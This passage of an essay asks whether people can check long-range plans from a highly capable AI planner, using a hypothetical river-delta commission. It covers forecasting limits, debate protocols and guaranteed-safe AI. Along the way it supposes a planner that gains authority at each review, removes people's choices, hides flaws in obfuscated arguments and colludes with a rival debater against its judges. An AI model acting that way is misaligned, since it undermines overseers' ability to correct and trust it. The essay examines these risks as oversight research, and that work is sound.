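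The results of a more recent tournament were less favorable to specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that domain experts did about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The forecasts were made in 2022, and the institute could score 38 questions by mid-2025, so the scored forecasts covered three years at most.

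### Why older forecasts are hard to score

People were publishing long-range forecasts long before Tetlock began collecting them. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found that he could learn little from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise, but nobody had kept the records needed to check them. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the two sources that could settle it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

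Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they claimed 50% confidence but a bad one if they claimed 90%. Without a simple rule for comparison, a long run of correct forecasts may only mean that the questions were easy. Many projects seem to have had no plan to check the results, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found few studies that could show why one method did better than another, and he was unsure how far any of them applied to his own employer's decisions.

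The commissioner can avoid most of these problems if she acts before she signs. She should ask for forecasts that her successors can score, such as "In year 25, the commission's own survey will find at least 80% of today's farmland above the high-tide line, with a probability of 70%." "The delta will remain habitable" is too vague to score. She should write some of the forecast questions herself, because a planner that chooses all of them can choose easy ones. She should also record the forecast she would get by simply extending the last decade's trend, so that her successors can see whether the planner did better.

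### How fast foresight runs out

Even a planner that answers such questions well will reach a limit in systems where small errors grow. Suppose its picture of the delta today is wrong by a small amount δ, and the error grows at a steady exponential rate λ. After t years the error is δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast is useful for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

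The predictability horizon is the time beyond which forecasts of a system are no better than a simple base rate. T equals this horizon when Δ is set to the base rate's error. A commissioner who needs more precision has to set Δ lower, which shortens T.

Suppose a planner's errors about the delta double every five years, so λ is about 0.139 per year, and its starting error is 1% of what is tolerable. It can then foresee about 33 years ahead. Reducing the starting error to 0.1% extends this to about 50 years, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 17 more. To see a full century ahead, the planner would need a starting error of about one-millionth of what is tolerable, roughly 10,000 times smaller than in the first case.

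Small errors can make a pinball's path unpredictable within seconds. According to *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. At that rate, nine collisions are enough to turn an error one-millionth of the tolerable size into an intolerable one. Weather forecasts fail after about two weeks. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no amount of intelligence can remove such limits entirely, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurement and chaotic motion magnifies whatever uncertainty is left.

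The formula does not cover everything in the delta. Chaos in the atmosphere makes the weather three weeks from now unpredictable, but anyone can predict that summer will be warmer than winter. Tetlock and colleagues point out that structural engineers cannot tell when a house will slide down a hill, though they can estimate how fast the risk rises with the slope and the soil. The commissioner can estimate how often storms of a given height should come and build for that, even if she never learns which year will bring the worst one. Nobody has measured λ for politics or technology, and it may not be constant.

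### The adviser and the chief executive

A planner's superior intellect may matter less over a century than over a week if each improvement in knowledge adds less foresight than the last. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made this argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), against the fear that AI systems will outmanoeuvre humanity with long-term strategies. In their account, a sophisticated forecaster is much more accurate than a simple rule over short and medium horizons, but further out the error of both rises to the same plateau, and extra skill helps little.

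Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains them in terms people can judge. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers would then decide. An AI chief executive instead picks a strategy that has no short explanation and shows no measurable progress along the way. The strategy pays off only if the company follows it to the end, so the owners would have to follow it blindly. Barak and Edelman liken this to a chess program sacrificing its queen, where the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies.

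In the delta, an adviser might propose a higher barrier at the river mouth because the land behind it is sinking by 4 millimetres a year, while a chief executive might propose flooding two healthy districts in year 12 for reasons no engineer could understand. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies people can't understand work in a world as unpredictable as the real one. If they are right, the commissioner loses very little by refusing every plan she would have to follow blindly.

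They also argue that the fair comparison is between an AI strategist and people who have their own AI tools. The commissioner can use other AI systems for bounded jobs, such as simulating a flood or auditing a budget, and those systems don't need long-term goals.

Some of their evidence is weak. They cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and doctors about 1.2 above. They infer that this kind of ability helps less with long-range decisions. But firms choose their leaders for many other qualities too, and we can learn little about a planner far more capable than both groups from the difference between Swedish doctors and executives.

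Part of the argument also rested on how developers trained AI in 2022, when reinforcement learning had had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings, and the impressive systems had learned mostly by predicting the next word. But developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, programming and work with tools, and they often reward the result of a long series of actions. Barak and Edelman's expectation that powerful systems would learn from short-term objectives is therefore now only partly true. It still fits the first stage of training, which consists largely of predicting the next word, but not later training that rewards the outcome of an entire task.

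Barak and Edelman also warned that the training signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer, and this premise has held up better. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 23,000 reaches a reward that comes after 1,000 steps. Developers can ease this problem by making dead ends rarer or by rewarding progress along the way, and agents do now complete tasks that take people many hours. But nobody can run the delta for 50 years, reset it and repeat the process thousands of times. A developer could train the planner in a simulated delta, but the planner would then learn the simulation's forecasts, including the wrong ones.

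### How good AI forecasters had become by late 2026

Forecasting contests give some idea of how much extra skill improves foresight. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites research published in 2015 by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. It found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Muehlhauser reports that in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before.

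AI systems caught up with many skilled forecasters during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as a test that draws some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

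The claim of parity is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI models that keep improving with human forecasts collected in a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the market questions, where ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, none had clearly beaten that price after a statistical correction for the number of tests. The winners of the Metaculus Cup may not have faced the best people either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches.

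None of these contests tests long-range forecasts. The cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over several years, but nobody has tested this rigorously. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, but no one can score that answer for another 14 years.

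Most contest questions are about whether something will happen, but the commissioner also needs to know what will happen if she approves the scheme and what will happen if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead her. If governments approve such schemes mainly when their deltas are already in trouble, approval will be associated with bad outcomes even where the schemes help.

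To study this, the institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. For long-range forecasts, the blog suggests removing an AI's knowledge of recent events and asking it to forecast them, though removing all of that knowledge would be difficult. *AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on earlier claims of parity that relied on questions about past events, partly because information about the answers had leaked into the research.

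Astral Codex Ten also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it a little, which may work badly when the trend itself is changing. Some of the trends that the delta depends on will probably change over a hundred years.

### Planning with less prediction

A planner doesn't have to forecast everything that could affect a plan. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter replied that a sensible person would ask a very capable AI for a plan to solve a problem, not for predictions of unpredictable things. The commenter added that a good planner would avoid plans that depended on such predictions.

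One way to do this is to keep correcting course. Suppose the commission surveys the delta every five years, and each survey brings the error back down to 1% of what is tolerable. By the next survey, the error has only doubled, to 2%. If the planner sets the recharge rates after each survey, it never needs to forecast more than five years ahead. But a barrier that takes 15 years to build needs a forecast at least that long, and by year 15 the error is 8%. If a village cannot move back after it leaves, the decision to move it may depend on year 50, when the error would be about ten times what is tolerable.

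Course correction therefore works well for pumps but badly for resettlement. It also gives the planner discretion, and it works only while someone can still change the plan.

A planner can also choose actions that make the future easier to predict. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* observes that skilled players often improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the game. If the scheme slows error growth so that errors double every 15 years instead of every five, the formula gives about 100 years of foresight from a starting error of 1%, with no improvement in knowledge. Engineers can also gain time with safety margins. A barrier design that tolerates errors ten times as large adds the same 17 years as a planner that knows ten times as much.

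But a planner could also make the delta predictable by taking choices away from people. It might propose running every pump itself and forbidding districts to change their own drainage. Later commissioners would then have less power to stop it. Its forecasts would also improve because fewer people could do anything unexpected, so a record of accurate forecasts may be evidence of control as much as of insight.

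For the same reason, unpredictability offers only limited protection against a planner with bad aims. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. A planner that wants control of the delta doesn't need to know what will happen in year 70. It can ask for slightly more authority at each review, because extra authority is useful in almost any future. Barak and Edelman could answer that the commissioners can accumulate power too, with their own AI tools, but that is true only if the commissioners notice the contest early enough.

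### When neither side can see

Suppose the planner promises that 90% of the delta will still be habitable in year 80. By the earlier numbers, the commissioner's engineers can see about 33 years ahead, and a planner that knows the delta ten times better can see about 50.

For the first 33 years, her engineers can make their own forecast and compare it with the planner's. Between years 33 and 50, the planner can foresee things that they cannot. If the recharge is going to bring salt into the wells in year 45, the planner may predict it, and she has to rely on it to report that honestly.

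Even if the planner is sincere, it has no good grounds for a promise about what happens after year 50. Errors grow so fast that a promise about year 80 could rest on nothing better than a base rate, and no base rate exists for such plans. Her engineers can't refute the promise either, because a forecast that the barriers will fail in year 80 would be just as weak. A rule that every plan goes ahead unless someone proves it will fail would therefore favour the planner, since nobody could supply the proof.

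The commissioner can still check whether the planner's numbers are consistent. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious barrier failure at 5% in the first five years. If the yearly risk stays constant, the compounding rule gives about 23% over 25 years and 64% over the century. Tetlock and colleagues found that people often raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. If the planner gives 10% for the whole century, that estimate implies the barriers become much safer after the first five years, and she can ask why. She can also ask why a sea-level forecast is as precise for year 80 as for year 10.

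A planner could pass these tests and still be wrong, because consistent numbers can all rest on the same bad assumption. But the person evaluating the plan can apply the tests on the day she receives it. She can also check some parts without forecasting anything, such as whether the barrier heights follow from the sea level the plan assumes.

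## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

An engineer can check the barrier heights in an afternoon, and the commissioner would like her staff to check the whole scheme the same way. Her staff don't need to plan as well as the AI agent if checking a plan is easier than making one. Researchers disagree about whether checking is still easier when the planner is far more capable than the people checking its work.

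### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, argued in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could not check a highly capable AI's plan. A planner that is better than people at some kind of problem considers options that never occur to them, so they can't foresee what it will propose. Reading the proposal won't tell them whether its results will be good, because the results depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. If the plan achieves something that people could not already achieve, it must also use some fact they lacked, even if only the fact that these actions would lead to the result they wanted.

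Yudkowsky concludes that people can trace all the effects of a plan in advance only when the planner is much weaker than they are in the relevant field. They could not do it even for an equally able human who was trying to fool them. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who receives the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were correct, that person would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew at the time.

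Suppose the planner has discovered how the clay above one layer of sand responds to pressure, and so tells the delta commission to recharge only that layer. Engineers who don't know how the clay responds can't tell from the pumping schedule that the land will rise, or that the foundations of a town 20 kilometres away will crack.

But a thirteenth-century household could switch the air conditioner on and feel the cold air within minutes. They could check what the machine does without knowing how it works, though they would miss any slow side effects. Air conditioners used CFCs for decades, and chemists only worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer some 40 years after they came into use. The commissioner is in a worse position than the household because the main result of her scheme is as slow to appear as its side effects.

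The essay is also about plans far more ambitious than hers. Yudkowsky meant "pivotal" acts, powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Much of the delta scheme is ordinary engineering, and a sea barrier designed by an AI agent is no harder to inspect than one designed by a person.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, responded in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim that people couldn't verify such plans was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued from practical experience, without offering a proof, that in nearly every field of research and development it is much easier to verify something than to produce it.

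In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike makes the same point about software. People are bad at finding bugs in code, but if a language model points to a line and gives an input that triggers the bug, a person can easily tell whether the bug is real.

Christiano also doubted that anyone would have to approve one enormous plan from a single machine. He expected developers to train early powerful systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that would involve many people at first. The delta commission could similarly divide its scheme into soil surveys, barrier designs, pump software and resettlement budgets, and give each part to people who can check it. But the whole scheme could fail even if every part passes. For example, the recharge could raise the groundwater and soften the soil under the barriers, though neither the pump team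 nor the barrier team made a mistake in its own work.

John Wentworth, another researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that their disagreement about whether checking is easier explains most of the difference between his expectations about AI and Christiano's. One reason to doubt that it is easier is that a checker has to know what to ask, and in many fields that is most of the expertise. A checker can also miss a subtle flaw. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap. Kempe had made an honest mistake, whereas a planner that wanted its overseers to miss a flaw would try to make it even harder to find.

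### Fixed plans and branching plans

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 works. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Most believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

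Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, write such a problem as

∃x. H(q, x)

Here q is the question, x is a proposed answer, and H is the judge's verdict on x. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the formula means that the judge will accept at least one answer. A fixed plan in a known model of the world has this form. The planner may search through billions of possible orders for the works, but her engineers only have to run the chosen one through the model, year by year, to see whether the land stays dry.

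A contingent plan has to work against everything the world might do in response. If x now stands for the planner's moves and y for the world's, the claim becomes

∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ … H(q, x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁, …)

The symbol ∀ means "for every". The formula means that there is a first move such that, whatever happens next, there is a second move, and so on to an end that the judge accepts. The delta's nine reviews allowed 19,683 histories. With 20 reviews and the same three outcomes at each, there would be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, and a commissioner who read one per second would need 110 years to read them all.

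A computer could run 3.5 billion simple simulations, and it may need far fewer. If only the number of good, middling and bad reviews matters, the histories lead to 231 end states. But the order of the reviews matters when a decision is irreversible, such as moving a village in year 20. A computer also can't do the whole job if a person has to judge whether each ending is acceptable.

A critic can refute the claim that the plan works in every history by showing the commissioner one history in which it fails. That history is only 20 entries long, so she can check it even if she could never have found it herself.

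### How debate works

In a method developed by Irving and colleagues, two AI agents take turns arguing before a human judge, who picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers hope is true.

In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case would cover beaches, weather and much else, but the judge hears only the line of argument the agents think will decide the question. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

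In the delta, the planner might claim its scheme keeps the farmland dry in every foreseen history. A rival agent picks a history in which the sea rises fast three times in a row and says the eastern barrier will not be ready. The planner replies that its branch for that case starts construction in year 15. They continue until they disagree about something the commissioner can check, such as whether the quarry can supply enough stone.

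The judge has then examined one path out of 3.5 billion. That path is good evidence about the others only if the opposing debater would have found a worse one had it existed. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debater who is too strong may tell lies that its opponent can't refute, and they suggest using the same model for both sides. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent AIs could cooperate against the people judging them. If only one side can win the debate, each AI has a reason to expose the other, but the two could still find that they gain more by cooperating.

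Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can do only quick checks can settle very hard questions by watching a short debate, if both debaters play perfectly. The judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in a game with a limited number of turns. The researchers describe the result as an analogy, since no real system plays perfectly and people are not algorithms.

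The commissioner can also use this method to check a long simulation. The planner states how high the land will be in year 50 and year 100, and the rival says which half of the century contains the error. The planner then gives a figure for the middle of that half, and they keep halving the period. After seven rounds they are arguing about a single year, which the commissioner then checks.

This works only if each year's state completely determines the next. When chance plays a part, a dishonest planner can choose a history with lucky weather. Suppose each year has an 80% chance of passing without a severe storm surge, and the planner presents a history with 50 quiet years in a row. Each year is plausible on its own, but the chance of all 50 is about one in 70,000.

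Irving and colleagues left this problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that can handle systems with randomness and that reduce the work an honest debater has to do, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more steps. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form a person could judge, so the delta planner would have to document its whole case in advance.

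### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows them both that the number is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She splits all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has to choose the range where she is lying, which would require him to find a factor. No known method can do that in a reasonable time when the primes are large enough, so he will probably choose the wrong range and lose.

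Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It also arose unplanned in earlier experiments on debate. In the delta, the planner might divide a barrier into ten stretches and claim each one stands on firm ground. A satellite survey shows that the barrier as a whole is sinking faster than ten sound stretches could, but the image is too coarse to show which stretch is weak. The rival knows the claim is false but has only a one-in-ten chance of pointing to the weak stretch.

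Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One agent, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check. The prover is rewarded if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named, and the reward depends on the size of the error.

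For the barrier, the estimator can give each of the ten stretches a 90% chance of being sound and still be certain that one is flawed. A stretch the prover picks at random is probably sound, in which case the estimate was only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover splits that stretch into ten again, the next error is at most one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find either.

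The theorem has two parts. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with only modestly more computation, although the bound on that computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a split. An honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and if its argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, then

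P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is. A ring of ten barrier sections that fails whenever one section fails has a ρ of 10. If each section has a 1% chance of being weaker than the planner claims, the whole ring could have a 10% chance of failing. Now suppose that a district has twelve pumps and any eight can keep it dry. At least five have to fail before the district floods, so ρ is 2.4 and the risk is at most 2.4%. This holds even if the pumps tend to fail together.

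Engineers like redundancy for the same reason, so the commissioner may not mind a method that favours it. But the method will also reject some sound plans because the planner can't find a stable argument for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The reward the theorem guarantees an honest prover also shrinks with each level of the debate. With ρ at 10 and three levels below the first claim, the reward is one ten-thousandth of a point, which may be too small to train on.

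Like Kempe's proof, an earlier version of the paper contained an error. Its main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version is dated July 2026.

### How well judges do

All these protocols assume that the judge gets the small claims right. Irving and colleagues tested a very weak judge, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels instead, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. In the four-pixel version, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

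In those results, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its answer later, the honest agent's win rate with four pixels fell to 59.7%. The delta planner should likewise have to put its claims in writing before the rival questions them. The agents in this experiment also couldn't lie about the pixels, so the judge always had some true evidence.

Later experiments mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in these experiments that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard question sets.

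Human judges are easier to sway than this might suggest. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had a language model rewrite one side's arguments to take advantage of a known bias, for example by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or exploiting the reader's first impressions. The model rewrote the arguments of the culprit's accuser in half of these debates and those of the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half.

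Rewriting one side moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few readers to establish the effect of any one of them. Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). The average is about 52%, barely better than guessing between the two suspects.

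The experiment doesn't show that debate is useless. It had no comparison group that judged the cases without a debate, and Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also told the debaters which side to take and which tricks to use, whereas Irving and colleagues would let both agents argue for the truth. Liu and colleagues did not test whether agents would learn such tricks in training.

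The commissioner could still hold each debate twice with the order reversed, as Irving and colleagues suggest. She might also ask for soil cores before the debate, since judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, and better judges may simply pay more attention to physical evidence.

### Proof inside a model of the world

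Mathematical proof could keep rhetoric from swaying the judge in part of the process. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes one such approach. It needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. An untrusted planner can do the hard work of finding the proof, because a simple program can check each step.

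For the delta, the proof might establish that, in model M, the scheme has at most a chance ε of failing. Let δ be the chance that M is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(failure in the real delta) ≤ ε + δ

If the planner proves that its plan has at most a 1% risk of failure in the model M, and M has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, the plan's actual risk of failure is at most 21%. Proving a risk a thousand times smaller lowers that limit only to about 20%. No proof inside M can reduce the 20%, because the proof takes M as given. To reduce it, engineers have to compare M with the real delta, and they can't do that for year 80 until year 80.

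The specification can also be wrong. If it requires 80% of the farmland to stay above the high-tide line, a plan that fills the soil with salt can satisfy it. Liu and colleagues point to the same weakness in AI training, where incomplete automatic checkers may accept work that doesn't do the intended task.

Proof is most useful when people built the system being modelled and know its rules. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could formally verify the security of a much wider range of computer systems. The commission could ask for a proof that the floodgate software never opens two particular gates at once. This would rule out one possible disaster, but engineers would still have to assess how the clay behaves.

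### What people have learned from superhuman players

Games offer some evidence that people can come to understand plans they could not have made. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, was so unusual that some professional commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

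Lisa Schut and colleagues later tried to teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a related program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked inside the program for concepts that were rare in human games, then showed grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After studying AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters were better at finding its moves in similar positions.

This weakens the air conditioner analogy, because it suggests that an overseer can sometimes learn the missing physics. But only a few players took part, and they were among the best in the world. The researchers also chose concepts that seemed teachable, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's play people still wouldn't understand. Both the Go and the chess players also had good reason to believe that the machine's moves were worth studying, because the programs had beaten very strong opponents at games that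 have fixed, complete rules and end within hours. A delta engineer who studies the planner's ideas about groundwater has no similar record of completed century-long plans to help her judge which ideas are right.

### When the last claim is a forecast

Debate and proof can help greatly with the parts of the delta scheme that people can evaluate on their own merits, such as software or the design of a bridge. They are harder to apply to its long-term strategy, which, according to Barak and Edelman, nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

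Suppose the planner wants to move a village in year 12, and the rival says that recharge could save it. They agree about the maps, the pumps and the clay. After several rounds, they disagree only about whether the upstream province will still release enough water in year 60. In Go, the novice could settle the dispute at this point by counting the score. The commissioner has no comparable way to check who is right, and political forecasts that far ahead are poor.

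Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Prover-estimator debate has the same limit because its last step relies on a person's judgement of the final claim. If that claim is about year 60, training will reward the forecast that sounds right to a judge today. With no evidence to settle the matter, presentation could influence the judge even more than it influenced the readers of the detective stories.

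The commissioner could tell the agents that answering "nobody can know this yet" can win the debate. Irving and colleagues recommend rewarding an agent that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission against its opponent. Otherwise a rival could defeat any plan by saying that the future is uncertain. In the village debate, the rival would have to show that the case for moving people depends on what the river will be like in year 60. The planner could answer by showing that the village floods even if the province releases all the water it can. If it succeeds, the commissioner no longer needs the forecast and can go back to checking maps, pumps and clay.

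## How well do people judge plans before they are carried out?

Once her staff have checked the maps, the pumps and the clay, the commissioner still has to judge whether the whole scheme is likely to work. A few researchers have measured how accurate such judgements are by asking people to assess plans before they were carried out, then comparing the assessments with the results.

### Research ideas before and after the work

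In an earlier study, experts who didn't know who had written each AI research proposal scored those from a language model above those from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic they preferred, had three months, and spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the finished papers and code.

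| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. They ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Scores given before the work were mostly poor predictors of scores given after it. Among the AI ideas, higher excitement scores beforehand tended to go with lower ones afterwards.

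Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and judged how interesting it would be if it did. They rarely looked closely at the experimental design. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons, a heavy need for computing power, and methods that hardly improved on a simple alternative.

Some AI ideas were also appealing because of steps that were too expensive to carry out. One was praised for proposing that native speakers of several languages judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead. Six AI ideas had their human evaluation replaced in this way, though excluding those ideas did not change the overall result. The delta planner could similarly impress the commissioner by proposing yearly soil cores at 5,000 sites, so she would need to ask how much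 of the plan would still work if the budget covered only 200.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and all were about ways to prompt language models. Newer models may write ideas that hold up better. But the reviewers tended to assume that an idea would succeed, and this could affect how they judge any plan, whoever wrote it.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Experts can find it hard to pick the better of two plans, even though comparing plans might be easier than scoring one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 experts to read pairs of competing research ideas and say which had done better on a set of standard tests. Five experts considered each of 45 difficult pairs, and their majority vote was right for 22 (48.9%), about the rate expected from guessing. Using only the most accurate expert on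 each topic raised the figure to 60%, but nobody could have known in advance who that would be.

The experts' agreement with one another was not much reassurance either, because it was only slightly higher than chance would produce. Each expert agreed with the majority about 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. Complicated mathematics also tended to mislead the experts when the more mathematical idea was the worse one.

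Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and let it search older papers. It was right for 29 of the same 45 pairs, seven more than the experts, who spent only about nine minutes on each pair. That lead is weak evidence that the model was better. But on the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time, while leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

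This suggests that a machine can learn to judge plans from enough results. The delta commission may be able to gather records of thousands of finished pumps and embankments, so a system trained on them could help judge those parts of the plan.

### Reviewing an agent's plan before it acts

An overseer can also correct a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for six simulated everyday tasks such as exchanging currency and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent's initial plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

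Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit them, 79% to 97%, depending on the plan, trusted it to produce the right outcome. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant said they left most of the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

Trusting a flawed plan sometimes worked. The agent paid a credit card bill correctly 78% of the time without any help, even though the researchers had marked its plan as imperfect. But the agent never succeeded with its plan for the currency task, which put two required exchanges into one step when it could perform only one action per step. When people could edit the plan, the success rate rose only to between 10% and 13%, because many of them missed the problem.

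Editing could also make a good plan worse. The agent set an alarm correctly about 90% of the time when people left its sound plan alone, but about 80% of the time when they could change it. Correcting the agent's actions as it worked helped more consistently. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when it worked alone and 23% of the time when people could step in.

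The participants were online workers handling pretend money. Agents have also improved a great deal since GPT-3.5. A more capable planner would make fewer simple mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to see. That matters most for resettlement, where the commissioner has to find the mistake in the plan itself.

### The record of large public projects

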